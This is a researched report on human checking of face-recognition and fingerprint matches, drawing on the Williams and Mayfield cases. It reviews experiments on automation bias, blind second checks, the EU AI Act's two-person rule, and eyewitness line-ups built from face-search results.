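The certainty score counts a plain "yes" or "no" as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as 0%. Accuracy at 5 pixels may look worse than guessing because the scoring appears to treat "unsure" as a wrong answer. More worryingly, between 30 and 10 pixels accuracy fell by more than 15 points while certainty (right-hand column) fell by about 2, so the volunteers had little idea that they were getting worse.

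The face in the Williams case had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. At that resolution, volunteers in this experiment judged about 60% of pairs correctly. The Michigan examiner had training and more time, but training may not help much with a bad picture. Merino and colleagues cite a study by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from at least 94% on the best images to between 45% and 54% on the worst.

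The software did much better than people on the same pairs. It got at least 95% correct at resolutions down to 10 pixels, but only 27% at 5 pixels. But the researchers made these pictures by shrinking clear, front-facing photographs, and frames from real security cameras also have bad angles, poor light and blur. If people stay confident as pictures get worse, a fixed minimum resolution is safer than leaving the decision to examiners, as Michigan did.

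### Time and repetition

Reviewers are less accurate when rushed, although the experiments disagree on how much time they need. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, set targets of 10 to 2 seconds per pair and found that accuracy began to drop between 8 and 2 seconds, depending on the experiment. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found a decline at targets of 4 seconds. More time does not always improve accuracy. In the study by Heyer and colleagues, faster judgments were more often right, possibly because easy decisions take less time.

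In both time-pressure studies, people also became more likely to answer "match" as the session went on, regardless of the time target. This matters for staff who check matches all day, especially if most of the matches are correct. An agency could measure the drift by adding pairs with known answers to their work. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists. Inserting known false matches would show how often staff wrongly accept a match, the error that leads to wrongful arrests.

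### Seeing the system's answer

Reviewers at work usually know that an algorithm has already matched the faces they are comparing, but the volunteers in the 2026 study did not. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of that knowledge in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave volunteers a booklet of 12 face pairs, and in most booklets each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people". Some volunteers read that a computer had made these decisions, and others read that a person had. The labels gave no evidence of the correct answer, because every pair was labelled "same" in one version of the booklet and "different" in the other.

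Volunteers without labels accepted 19% of the false matches. Those with labels accepted 25% when the label read "same" and 17% when it read "different". The labels did not measurably change how well volunteers could tell faces apart (their sensitivity), but a "same" label lowered the degree of resemblance they required to accept a match (a change in response bias). Every flag in real use amounts to a "same" label, so the relevant change is from 19% to 25%, or six more acceptances per hundred false matches.

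A label from a person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's. "Automation bias" is therefore too narrow a name for this effect, and a warning about the limits of computers would address only part of the problem.

In an earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people generally matched faces less accurately when a pair carried a wrong label than when its label said the system had reached no decision. Labels also have more influence when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) that the effect was stronger when the people in the photographs wore masks.

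*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 volunteers judged pairs of faces before and after seeing a simulated system's answer. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds before first answering, and they knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79% with the system's help. But the system was wrong on six pairs, and in 138 of the 774 judgments of those pairs, volunteers switched from the right answer to the system's wrong one. Those who had described their first answer as a guess switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt sure.

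The drop in accuracy on these pairs was somewhat larger with time limits of 2 and 5 seconds than with 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference because it included only two system errors at each time limit. The faces also disappeared before the second answer, so the volunteers had to decide whether to defer to the system without looking again. Reviewers who can look at the pictures again might do better.

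The volunteers erred by deferring to the system, but they also overruled it when it was right, so their final answers were less accurate than the system's at every time limit. This second mistake does not harm a person wrongly flagged, but it causes the police to lose genuine leads. An agency that wants the reviewer's own opinion can ask for it before revealing the system's decision, as Hua and colleagues did to get the first answers in their experiment.

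### Scores and personal details

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should see similarity scores. Mueller and colleagues favour showing them. They tested 110 Londoners on 160 pairs, of which only 10% showed different people. One group saw the system's score for each pair, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups. The group without scores was more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the system's decision on a pair, apparently because so many earlier pairs had been matches. The system also raised this group's confidence as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. Volunteers who could see that a score was close to the threshold were more cautious.

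The system in this experiment was right about every pair, so the volunteers had no errors to catch. A score can help reviewers notice a false match that barely passes the threshold, but a close look-alike's high score would make them more confident in the mistake.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, favor hiding scores at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of those who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

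Naser and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy from showing scores, hiding them or telling people to ignore them. They had only 20 volunteers in each group, too few to rule out a modest effect. Among volunteers who saw one face at a time, those told to ignore the scores wrongly picked someone from 52% of the lists without the right face, compared with 24% for those who saw no scores. Among volunteers who saw the faces in a grid, the difference was reversed, at 22% compared with 31%, so it may be due to chance. The evidence so far is clearer that scores sway people's impressions than that they sway decisions, and the reason to hide them is mainly caution.

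Personal details did change decisions in a second task, in which Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned each of three candidates one piece of background: a record of similar crimes, service in the Coast Guard, or a prison term that covered the date of the robbery. Of the 84 volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the record, 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard and 26% the man who had been in prison. The prisoner was therefore chosen about as often as the Coast Guard veteran, despite having a perfect alibi. The researchers suspect that many volunteers noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates, which is plausible, since most did badly on an attention check.

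The effects of scores and personal details are hard to compare because the faces were all white in the task with scores and all Black in the task with personal details. Most of the volunteers were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. None of the volunteers was a professional. Even so, hiding a candidate's record from the person comparing faces removes nothing they need, because a record has no bearing on whether two pictures show the same man. An alibi does matter, but it needs to go to someone whose job is to check it.

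An earlier reviewer's decision can also sway the next reviewer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), volunteers learned what a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had supposedly decided. Their answers and confidence shifted towards that decision, and volunteers who were good at recognising faces were no better at resisting it.

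## Experiments on a second, independent check

An agency can add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer catches errors the first missed, and perhaps on whether the second knows the first one's answer. The most evidence on both points comes from fingerprint laboratories, where a second examiner routinely checks each match. In 2004 this check failed in a case that led the FBI to change how it works.

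### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared a picture of it through Interpol. The FBI searched its criminal file, and the software returned 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. On 19 March an examiner, Terry Green, concluded that the print was Mayfield's. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match, and the unit's chief, Michael Wieners, agreed.

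The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombing. On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police's comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without first asking why the Spanish disagreed.

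The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony the authorities want to secure. His lawyers chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, and the court appointed him to examine the print. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

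Four experienced examiners had made the same mistake. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, puts much of the blame on the database search. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate was wrong, and among millions of prints the software had found one unusually similar to his. Ten of the features that the examiners used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. After finding these, the examiners began to "see" further features in the smudged print that were really in Mayfield's. The upper left part of the smudged print plainly did not fit, but they explained it away as a separate touch of the bag.

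Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The Inspector General could not establish whether this swayed him, because he declined an interview and had kept no record of his reasoning. Other witnesses said Massey was careful and insisted on seeing the original inked prints. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased his review, and he had not done a full comparison. The investigators still found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure, largely because Moses had reached the same conclusion without any pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

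Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than that reasoning suggests. He faced no office pressure, but the court had asked him to check an FBI identification, so he knew what the FBI had concluded. Nobody knows what a blind examiner would have said. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, and they rejected it. After the FBI sent someone to Madrid to argue its case, three Spanish teams looked again and found seven features that seemed to match, but also differences they could not reconcile. A check can therefore succeed without being blind, at least when it is done by a separate laboratory that has not already committed to the match.

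Facts from the field investigation that did not connect Mayfield to Madrid also made the fingerprint match seem more reliable to the laboratory. The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but by the time the Spanish objected they had learned of it and of his terrorist client. One of them conceded that they might have looked again more sceptically if the man had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

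### Large tests of fingerprint examiners

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee called for research on how accurate examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test. The researchers recruited 169 practising examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. In the other 224, the prints came from different people, and the researchers took these pairs from difficult results of searches of FBI records on more than 58 million people. Examiners could attribute both prints to the same person, rule that out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject a print as unusable.

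The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of different people's prints, or about one in 700. No two examiners made the same error. On one of the six pairs, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 correctly excluded the person. Ulery and colleagues infer that routine blind checks would have caught all six.

The test produced only six false matches, but an average of 23 examiners saw each pair. If these six pairs were typical, about 130 other people examined them without repeating the error. That would be unlikely if a second examiner had more than about a 2% chance of making the same mistake. The false matches in this test therefore seem to have been mostly personal lapses, the kind of error a second person is best placed to catch.

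Wrong exclusions were far more common than wrong identifications. Examiners excluded the right person in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. If two examiners' errors were unrelated, both would wrongly exclude the same person 0.56% of the time. The researchers estimate 0.85%, because some comparisons were hard for everybody. The earlier formula for correlated errors gives a correlation of only about 0.04, and a second examiner would still catch nearly nine in ten of the first one's wrong exclusions.

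The test also casts doubt on how the FBI's verifiers worked before 2004. Wieners told the Inspector General that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Examiners disagree more often when they work independently. In 4.8% of the test's decisions on matching pairs, an examiner failed to identify a print that most of the others had correctly identified. If verifiers had declined to confirm even 1% of several thousand matches, Wieners would have faced dozens of disputes. Everyday casework may be easier than the test, and supervisors could quietly ask someone else when a verifier declined. Even so, the complete absence of disputes suggests that verifiers were relying on the first examiner's answer.

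False matches were also rare in most later tests. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints returned by the FBI's newer search system. Counting all their responses, the examiners wrongly identified about 0.2% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded about 4.2% of those from the same person. The similar-looking prints that a better search of a larger database can return do not seem to have caused many false matches. For palm prints, *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a false match rate of 0.7% in a test of 226 examiners.

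*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) found a higher rate of false matches. Examiners made 42 in 995 definite conclusions about prints from different people, although 35 of these may have been clerical errors. A talk about the study, Crime Scene Investigator Network's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, reports that an independent second examiner caught every one. This is encouraging, but if most were clerical errors it is also unsurprising, because two people rarely make the same one.

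### When two examiners are likely to make the same mistake

A 2023 test of firearms examiners had a much worse result. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes how the company Collaborative Testing Services sent about 280 examiners a reference bullet and four others to compare with it. None of the four came from the same gun as the reference. Almost all the examiners excluded the one that was obviously different. On the other three, they declared a false match 19.2% of the time.

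At that rate, a second examiner would repeat the first one's false match about a fifth of the time, even if the two never spoke. The true figure could be higher, because the marks on the bullets were clearer in some test kits than in others, and two examiners given the same poor specimen would be more likely to make the same mistake. A second check would still catch most of the errors, but it would miss many more than the fingerprint results suggest.

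These firearms examiners may have expected at least one bullet to match, and some admitted guessing. The test is therefore a poor measure of error rates in casework, and Collaborative Testing Services itself says its tests are unsuitable for that use. But the results show that the value of a second opinion depends on the cause of the error. Almost any colleague will catch a false match that only one examiner in 30 would make, but a second examiner helps less when the specimen itself causes one in five to make the error.

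Mayfield's print was of the second sort, and it misled four people, although only Green began without knowing someone else's conclusion. The 2011 test included hard pairs from a huge database but apparently none as deceptive as Mayfield's, so its finding that blind checks would have caught every false match may not hold for rare, extreme look-alikes.

### Knowing the first examiner's answer

In the best-known experiment on this question, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*) retested five fingerprint experts, each on a pair of prints they had declared a match in a real case years earlier. A colleague showed each expert their old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and asked for an opinion. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide,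 and one stood by the original match.

Five people are too few to estimate a rate, and the story pushed them towards rejecting true matches, not accepting false ones. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested the verification step more directly in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage of the ACE-V methodology*. Experts who received a biasing prompt gave fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than a control group. Novices were more likely to make an error by following a wrong prompt. Outside information can evidently sway experts, but there is less evidence that an earlier answer leads them to declare false matches.

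Scurich and Albright cite a larger effect in a European laboratory study of firearms casework. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times as high when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. If examiners who knew the first conclusion had disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would have disagreed in about 9%. The gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. Nobody knew which bullets really matched, so some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes.

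Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people independently reached the same conclusion. They mention an examiner in the 2023 bullet test who made a false match, which a colleague verified while knowing the examiner's conclusion. They are right that a court or a detective could give such agreement too much weight. But the Spanish police caught the Mayfield error while knowing the FBI's view, so a non-blind check can be better than none.

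Seeing an earlier answer seems to have a real but moderate effect on how people match faces. In the booklet experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, volunteers accepted about a third more false matches when a label read "same person". Hiding the first answer from the second checker is therefore worth doing, but most of the errors would remain.

### Revealing information in stages

The FBI introduced a form of blind check after the Mayfield case. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners must now analyse the print from the scene and record what they see before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so the original record stays unchanged. Researchers call this kind of procedure linear sequential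 unmasking. It is meant to prevent the circular reasoning that misled Green, who had found features in the Madrid print after seeing them in Mayfield's.

In an ordinary check, the second examiner still knows the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI adds a blind check when a case depends on a single print, as Mayfield's did. A supervisor chooses the blind checker from a different team, so the checker is less likely to have overheard talk about the case. The checker receives unmarked photographs instead of images from the search screen, because the screen images would reveal that the computer had proposed the match.

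If supervisors sent only matches for blind checking, the checker would know the first examiner's conclusion, so the FBI also sends cases in which the first examiner excluded the person or could not decide. It had considered planting decoys, as the Inspector General recommended, but finding convincing ones took too much time. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the first conclusion from a blind package. All of these examiners had also been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely unusual before.

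These interviews suggest that the culture changed, but they do not show how many false matches the new checks have stopped. The only figures come from a small review just after the Mayfield case, in which new examiners who did not know the earlier conclusions rechecked 16 identifications that the laboratory had made from digital images. They confirmed all 16. If one in ten such identifications were wrong, a sample of 16 would still contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

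### Combining independent judgements of faces

Two people's judgements can also be averaged, so that neither has to approve the other's work. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 57 forensic face examiners, several other groups of people and four algorithms. People rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a random matching pair higher than a random non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

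The typical examiner scored 0.93, the typical student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging several examiners' ratings improved accuracy and made it depend less on which examiner received a case. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings, and typically gave a perfect score, probably because people and software make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

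Police could not copy this method directly. The algorithms in the experiment rated pairs that somebody else had chosen. In a police search, the algorithm has already picked the candidate because it scored the faces as similar, so its high score adds no new evidence. An agency would need a second algorithm that played no part in the search, but the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues shows that even separate versions of a matcher often favour the same wrong person. The accuracy score measures only how well people and algorithms rank pairs, so someone would still have to decide how high an average rating must be before police may act on it.

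Most later research has studied reviewers who work after the algorithm. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish this arrangement, in which a person waits for the software's decision and then reviews it, from one in which people and software judge separately and someone combines the results. Reviewing after the software often loses the benefit of the person's independence. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who saw the system's answer before giving a final one were less accurate than the system alone.

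Nobody seems to have tested two blind reviewers on false matches from modern face search software, but the results for single reviewers set limits on what a second could add. Untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the false matches in the strictest band that Edakoth and colleagues tested. By the earlier formula, two such reviewers would both accept between 4% and 21% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

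### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second check on matches from remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Users of these systems may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as those at passport gates.

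The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A government can therefore exempt the agencies that can arrest, detain or deport someone over a false match. The rule is also not yet in force. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act does not define "separately". Its preamble says that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. An agency could satisfy a loose reading with two clicks on the same screen. The Michigan examiner and the colleague who approved the Williams match in four minutes would probably have passed. If the experiments are right, a separate verification needs to meet stricter conditions:

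- The second reviewer gets the original pictures, without the first reviewer's answer, marks or notes, and records a conclusion before the two talk.
- Somebody other than the first reviewer chooses the second, preferably from another team and never someone whose promotion depends on the first.
- Some of the cases that reviewers receive are known non-matches. Article 14(5) applies only once the system has reported a match, so without these both reviewers would know the computer's answer, even if neither knew the other's.
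- An operator who picked the face from a candidate list does not count as one of the two. That person has already chosen the match and would be checking their own work.
- A disagreement stops any action, or sends the case to new reviewers. The Inspector General warned that a discussion to settle the conflict could let one examiner talk the other round.

The last condition matters most when the two reviewers differ in rank. Detroit's rules also require review by two examiners and then a supervisor, and a junior examiner may find it hard to keep disagreeing with both the other examiner and the supervisor.

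Meeting all these conditions would keep the first answer from influencing the second check, but it would not make two similar faces easier to tell apart. When the person flagged closely resembles the person sought, a different kind of evidence is more useful than another comparison. Investigators had found no other evidence that specifically tied Mayfield to the attack, and that should have counted for more than a third and fourth opinion on the same fingerprint.

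## Experiments on witness line-ups after a face search

After a face match, police often put the suspect's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The witness's choice is weaker evidence than usual if software picked the suspect for looking like the culprit. An experiment from July 2026 tested how much this weakening depends on the size of the gallery, the set of photographs the software searches.

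### How a photo line-up works

An American police line-up usually consists of six photographs, known as a "six-pack". One shows the suspect and the other five show fillers, people known to be innocent of the crime. Officers show the photographs all together (a simultaneous line-up) or one at a time (a sequential line-up). The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) accepts both methods in its guidance *Eyewitness Identification*.

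Fillers make guessing less dangerous because police already know they are innocent, so mistakenly picking one harms nobody. Many witnesses guess. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), an expert report for Robert Williams's lawyers, cites records of nearly 17,000 real witnesses in which almost 40% of the picks were fillers. If guesses fall evenly on all six photographs, about another 8% of the picks were guesses that landed on the suspect.

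A line-up doesn't protect an innocent suspect who stands out. Researchers usually test for this by giving people who never saw the culprit a short description and asking them to find the suspect. If they can't, the line-up is considered fair, according to *Towards Recommender Systems for Police Photo Lineup* (2017). But a line-up could easily pass this test when the suspect is a look-alike of the culprit. All six men might fit "thirties, short beard, heavy build" equally well, while only one has a face like the culprit's. A witness who remembers the face would notice the resemblance, but the test would miss it because the people taking it have only the description.

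Kovera thinks Williams looked more like the thief than the fillers did, because a detective had taken the fillers from a collection of saved pictures without checking how closely they resembled the thief. Witnesses tend to pick the face that best fits their memory, as long as the fit seems good enough, so they would have been more likely to pick Williams than a filler.

An innocent suspect found through a fingerprint is not at the same disadvantage in a line-up as one found through a face search, because the match does not depend on looking like the culprit. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whose fingerprint resembled Ouhnane Daoud's. There was no reason for their faces to be alike, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have been no more likely to pick Mayfield than to pick a filler.

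### The gallery-size experiment

Argueta and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to test how gallery size affects a later line-up. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and collected results from 622 line-ups, about six per student.

For each line-up, a student first studied a booking photograph of the "culprit". The student then sorted eight more photographs, four of him and four of similar men, and could not continue until every photograph was in the right pile. This usually took one to five minutes. After a break of about a minute, the student saw six line-up photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Students could change an answer later in the line-up but could not look at a photograph again. The instructions came from a form used by police and prosecutors in Portland, Oregon.

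Some line-ups contained a new photograph of the culprit. The others replaced him with an innocent look-alike, who was the highest-ranked wrong match in a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. All the line-ups for a given culprit used the same five fillers. Software had ranked these fillers 21st to 25th for resemblance to the culprit among the remaining candidates in the 5,000-photograph gallery, so they were probably more plausible alternatives to the suspect than a detective's saved pictures would be.

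| Person in the suspect's place | Students picked that person | Students picked a filler | Students picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The fillers worked as intended with the two smaller galleries, where students picked the average filler in 6% to 7% of line-ups, nearly as often as the look-alike. With the largest gallery, students picked the look-alike in 20.2% of line-ups and the average filler in 8.5%. The rise in look-alike picks was statistically significant, and the researchers found a similar rise when they left out students who had changed their minds.

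Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Those who picked someone averaged 7.5 when the culprit was present, and 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 when the look-alike came from the small, medium and large galleries. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on picks. Confidence was higher with the large gallery than with the medium one, but not significantly higher than with the small one. The averages also don't measure how sure students were about the look-alike himself, because they include students who picked fillers. In the large-gallery line-ups, two-thirds of the students who picked anyone picked a filler.

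### What a witness's pick is worth

These pick rates give a likelihood ratio for a witness's choice. Students were 6.7 times as likely to pick the culprit as a look-alike from the smallest gallery (54.9% against 8.2%), but only 2.7 times as likely to pick him as a look-alike from the largest. In the earlier example, 31% of face matches were right. A pick with a ratio of 6.7 would raise that to 75%. A ratio of 2.7 would raise it to only 55%, so a detective who had only a face match from the largest gallery and a witness's pick would still have the wrong person almost half the time.

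A line-up can also protect an innocent suspect, because students did not pick even the closest look-alikes 80% of the time. If police dropped every suspect the witness did not pick, they would avoid as many wrongful arrests as the careful reviewer in the earlier table. They would also drop 45% of the culprits, so they may be reluctant to follow this rule. If they try more witnesses instead, the suspect is less protected. If each witness has a 20.2% chance of wrongly picking the look-alike, and witnesses err independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will pick the look-alike.

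Witnesses can also agree on the wrong person, because a strong resemblance can fool them all. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom one victim identified in the street and four others then picked from police line-ups. According to Kovera, more than one witness had identified the same innocent person in 32% of the mistaken-identification cases in the Innocence Project's database of DNA exonerations.

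The ratio of 2.7 is a rough estimate. The 20.2% comes from 21 picks spread over six look-alikes, so one unusually close look-alike could have raised it noticeably. Even if the faces were typical, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4 because of sampling error.

The comparison also mixes different students and faces. Argueta and colleagues ran the experiment in two phases, using the culprit's own photograph only in the first and the largest gallery only in the second. Between phases, they replaced two of the six culprits because pictures from the largest gallery had already appeared in those men's line-ups. Students also picked fillers more often with the largest gallery, though not significantly. Those in the second phase may have been more willing to pick someone, or their line-ups may have been harder. If they were more willing, they might also have picked the culprit more often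 if shown his photograph, and the true ratio would be higher than 2.7. Among students who picked anyone, the look-alike's share rose from 20% with the smaller galleries to 32% with the largest, a proportionally smaller rise than the one from 8% to 20%.

The largest gallery also came from a later version of the photograph collection, so the galleries differed in more than size. The look-alikes' similarity scores rose more between 5,000 and 24,000 photographs, a less than fivefold increase, than between 500 and 5,000, a tenfold increase. With so few faces, this could be chance.

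The students learned each face from several clear photographs and took the test about a minute later. Most real witnesses get a shorter look and wait longer, so they would probably recognise fewer culprits. All the faces belonged to African-American men, and the researchers did not record the students' race, so they could not tell how much the difficulty of recognising faces of another race affected the results. Students also relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected photographs of the culprit because his hair had changed.

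Police galleries are far larger than the experiment's gallery of 24,000, so their best look-alikes would probably be closer than any in the experiment. The figure of 2.7 may therefore be too high for real searches, despite the flaws that could make it too low. In most police searches, a human examiner chooses the suspect, whereas the experiment used the software's top match. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an examiner would help much, because the other candidates would also be close look-alikes.

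### Blind line-ups and better fillers

Many psychologists defend line-ups that police run properly. Two leading researchers, John Wixted and Gary Wells, argue that a witness's confidence at the first identification is a good guide to accuracy. The US Justice Department cited their work when it advised investigators to record that confidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Students in the Notre Dame experiment were also more confident on average when the culprit was present.

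But Wixted and Wells attach conditions, which Kovera lists. The line-up must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out. Police must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, and the officer running the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect. That officer must also record the witness's confidence immediately. A suspect chosen by face search may stand out even if police do everything else correctly.

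The instructions given to witnesses and the officer's knowledge of who the suspect is still matter. In an experiment that Kovera describes, students saw a staged act of vandalism and later viewed a live line-up without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked an innocent person, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be. In a study by Greathouse and Kovera, a witness's pick of the suspect was twice as good a sign of guilt when the officer did not know who the suspect was. Officers who did know steered witnesses from fillers to the suspect, apparently without officers or witnesses noticing. If such steering halved a ratio of 2.7, a pick would raise the share of correct matches in the example from 31% to only 38%.

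Police broke several of these rules in the Williams case. According to Kovera, telling Katherine Johnston about the face match beforehand would have weakened the later warning that the culprit might not be in the line-up. Johnston also took seven minutes to choose. In the studies Kovera reviews, accurate witnesses usually decided within 36 seconds, but unlike Johnston, they were working from memory.

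Good procedure removes police influence, but it cannot make the suspect look less like the culprit. Editing the photos can fix some unfair line-ups. In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people on suspects with distinctive features. Leaving those features unaltered made it harder for witnesses to tell innocent suspects from guilty ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with 'Unfair' Lineups*. An officer can hide a distinctive mark or give the fillers the same one, but nobody can edit out a general resemblance without changing the face the witness is supposed to judge.

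Better fillers are a more promising remedy. If students had spread their picks evenly over the six photographs in the largest-gallery line-ups, they would have picked the look-alike about 10% of the time instead of 20%. The ratio would then be about 5 if they still recognised the culprit as often, but they probably would not, because similar fillers also make the culprit harder to pick out. Researchers have argued for decades about how similar fillers should be, as Police Professional's *Counter-intuitive approach to line-ups improves eyewitness reliability* recounts.

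Equally good look-alikes are also hard to find in practice. Police cannot safely take them from the rest of the candidate list, because fillers must be known to be innocent and one of those people might be the culprit. Police could instead search a separate gallery of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who were in prison that day. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Detroit's rules would prevent it, because they bar the use of look-alikes and pictures from face searches as fillers. That rule stops fillers from being confusingly similar to the suspect, but it can leave the suspect as the only close look-alike in the line-up.

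*Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) recommends face recognition for finding suspects and building line-ups. In the study, 237 people watched six videos of real crimes and were tested on six-photo line-ups. Software that compared frames from the videos with the same line-up photographs did better than the people, whether the video was clear or not. But the software compared each culprit with only six faces, and the innocent suspects were people whom human raters had judged similar, not the closest matches from a large gallery. The study therefore shows that software can outperform memory on an ordinary line-up, but it does not show that a line-up is a good check on a face search.

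### Evidence before the line-up

Another approach is to require evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone of the specific crime before police show that person to a witness. This is one of nine recommendations in the guidelines that Wells and five other researchers wrote in 2020 for the American Psychology-Law Society, which adopted them as policy.

Kovera, one of the six, explains that this raises the share of line-ups that contain the culprit. A pick with a ratio of 2.7 raises the chance of guilt from 31% to 55%, but from 80% to 92%. Police cannot be relied on to judge the chance of guilt informally, since her research found that officers often overestimate it when the evidence is weak.

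The guideline leaves room for dispute over whether a face match alone is enough to justify a line-up. Kovera argues that it is not, partly because Detroit's policy treated a match as only a lead. The ACLU agrees in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit. It cites the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, which says police need a "substantial basis" for believing the suspect guilty before a line-up. The ACLU argues that a list of possible matches cannot provide that basis.

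However, a face match does connect a person to a specific crime, unlike a criminal record or a hunch. It can also be fairly reliable, as in the earlier example, where 80% of matches were right under a strict threshold. Some searches might therefore meet the standard, although the one in the Williams case would not.

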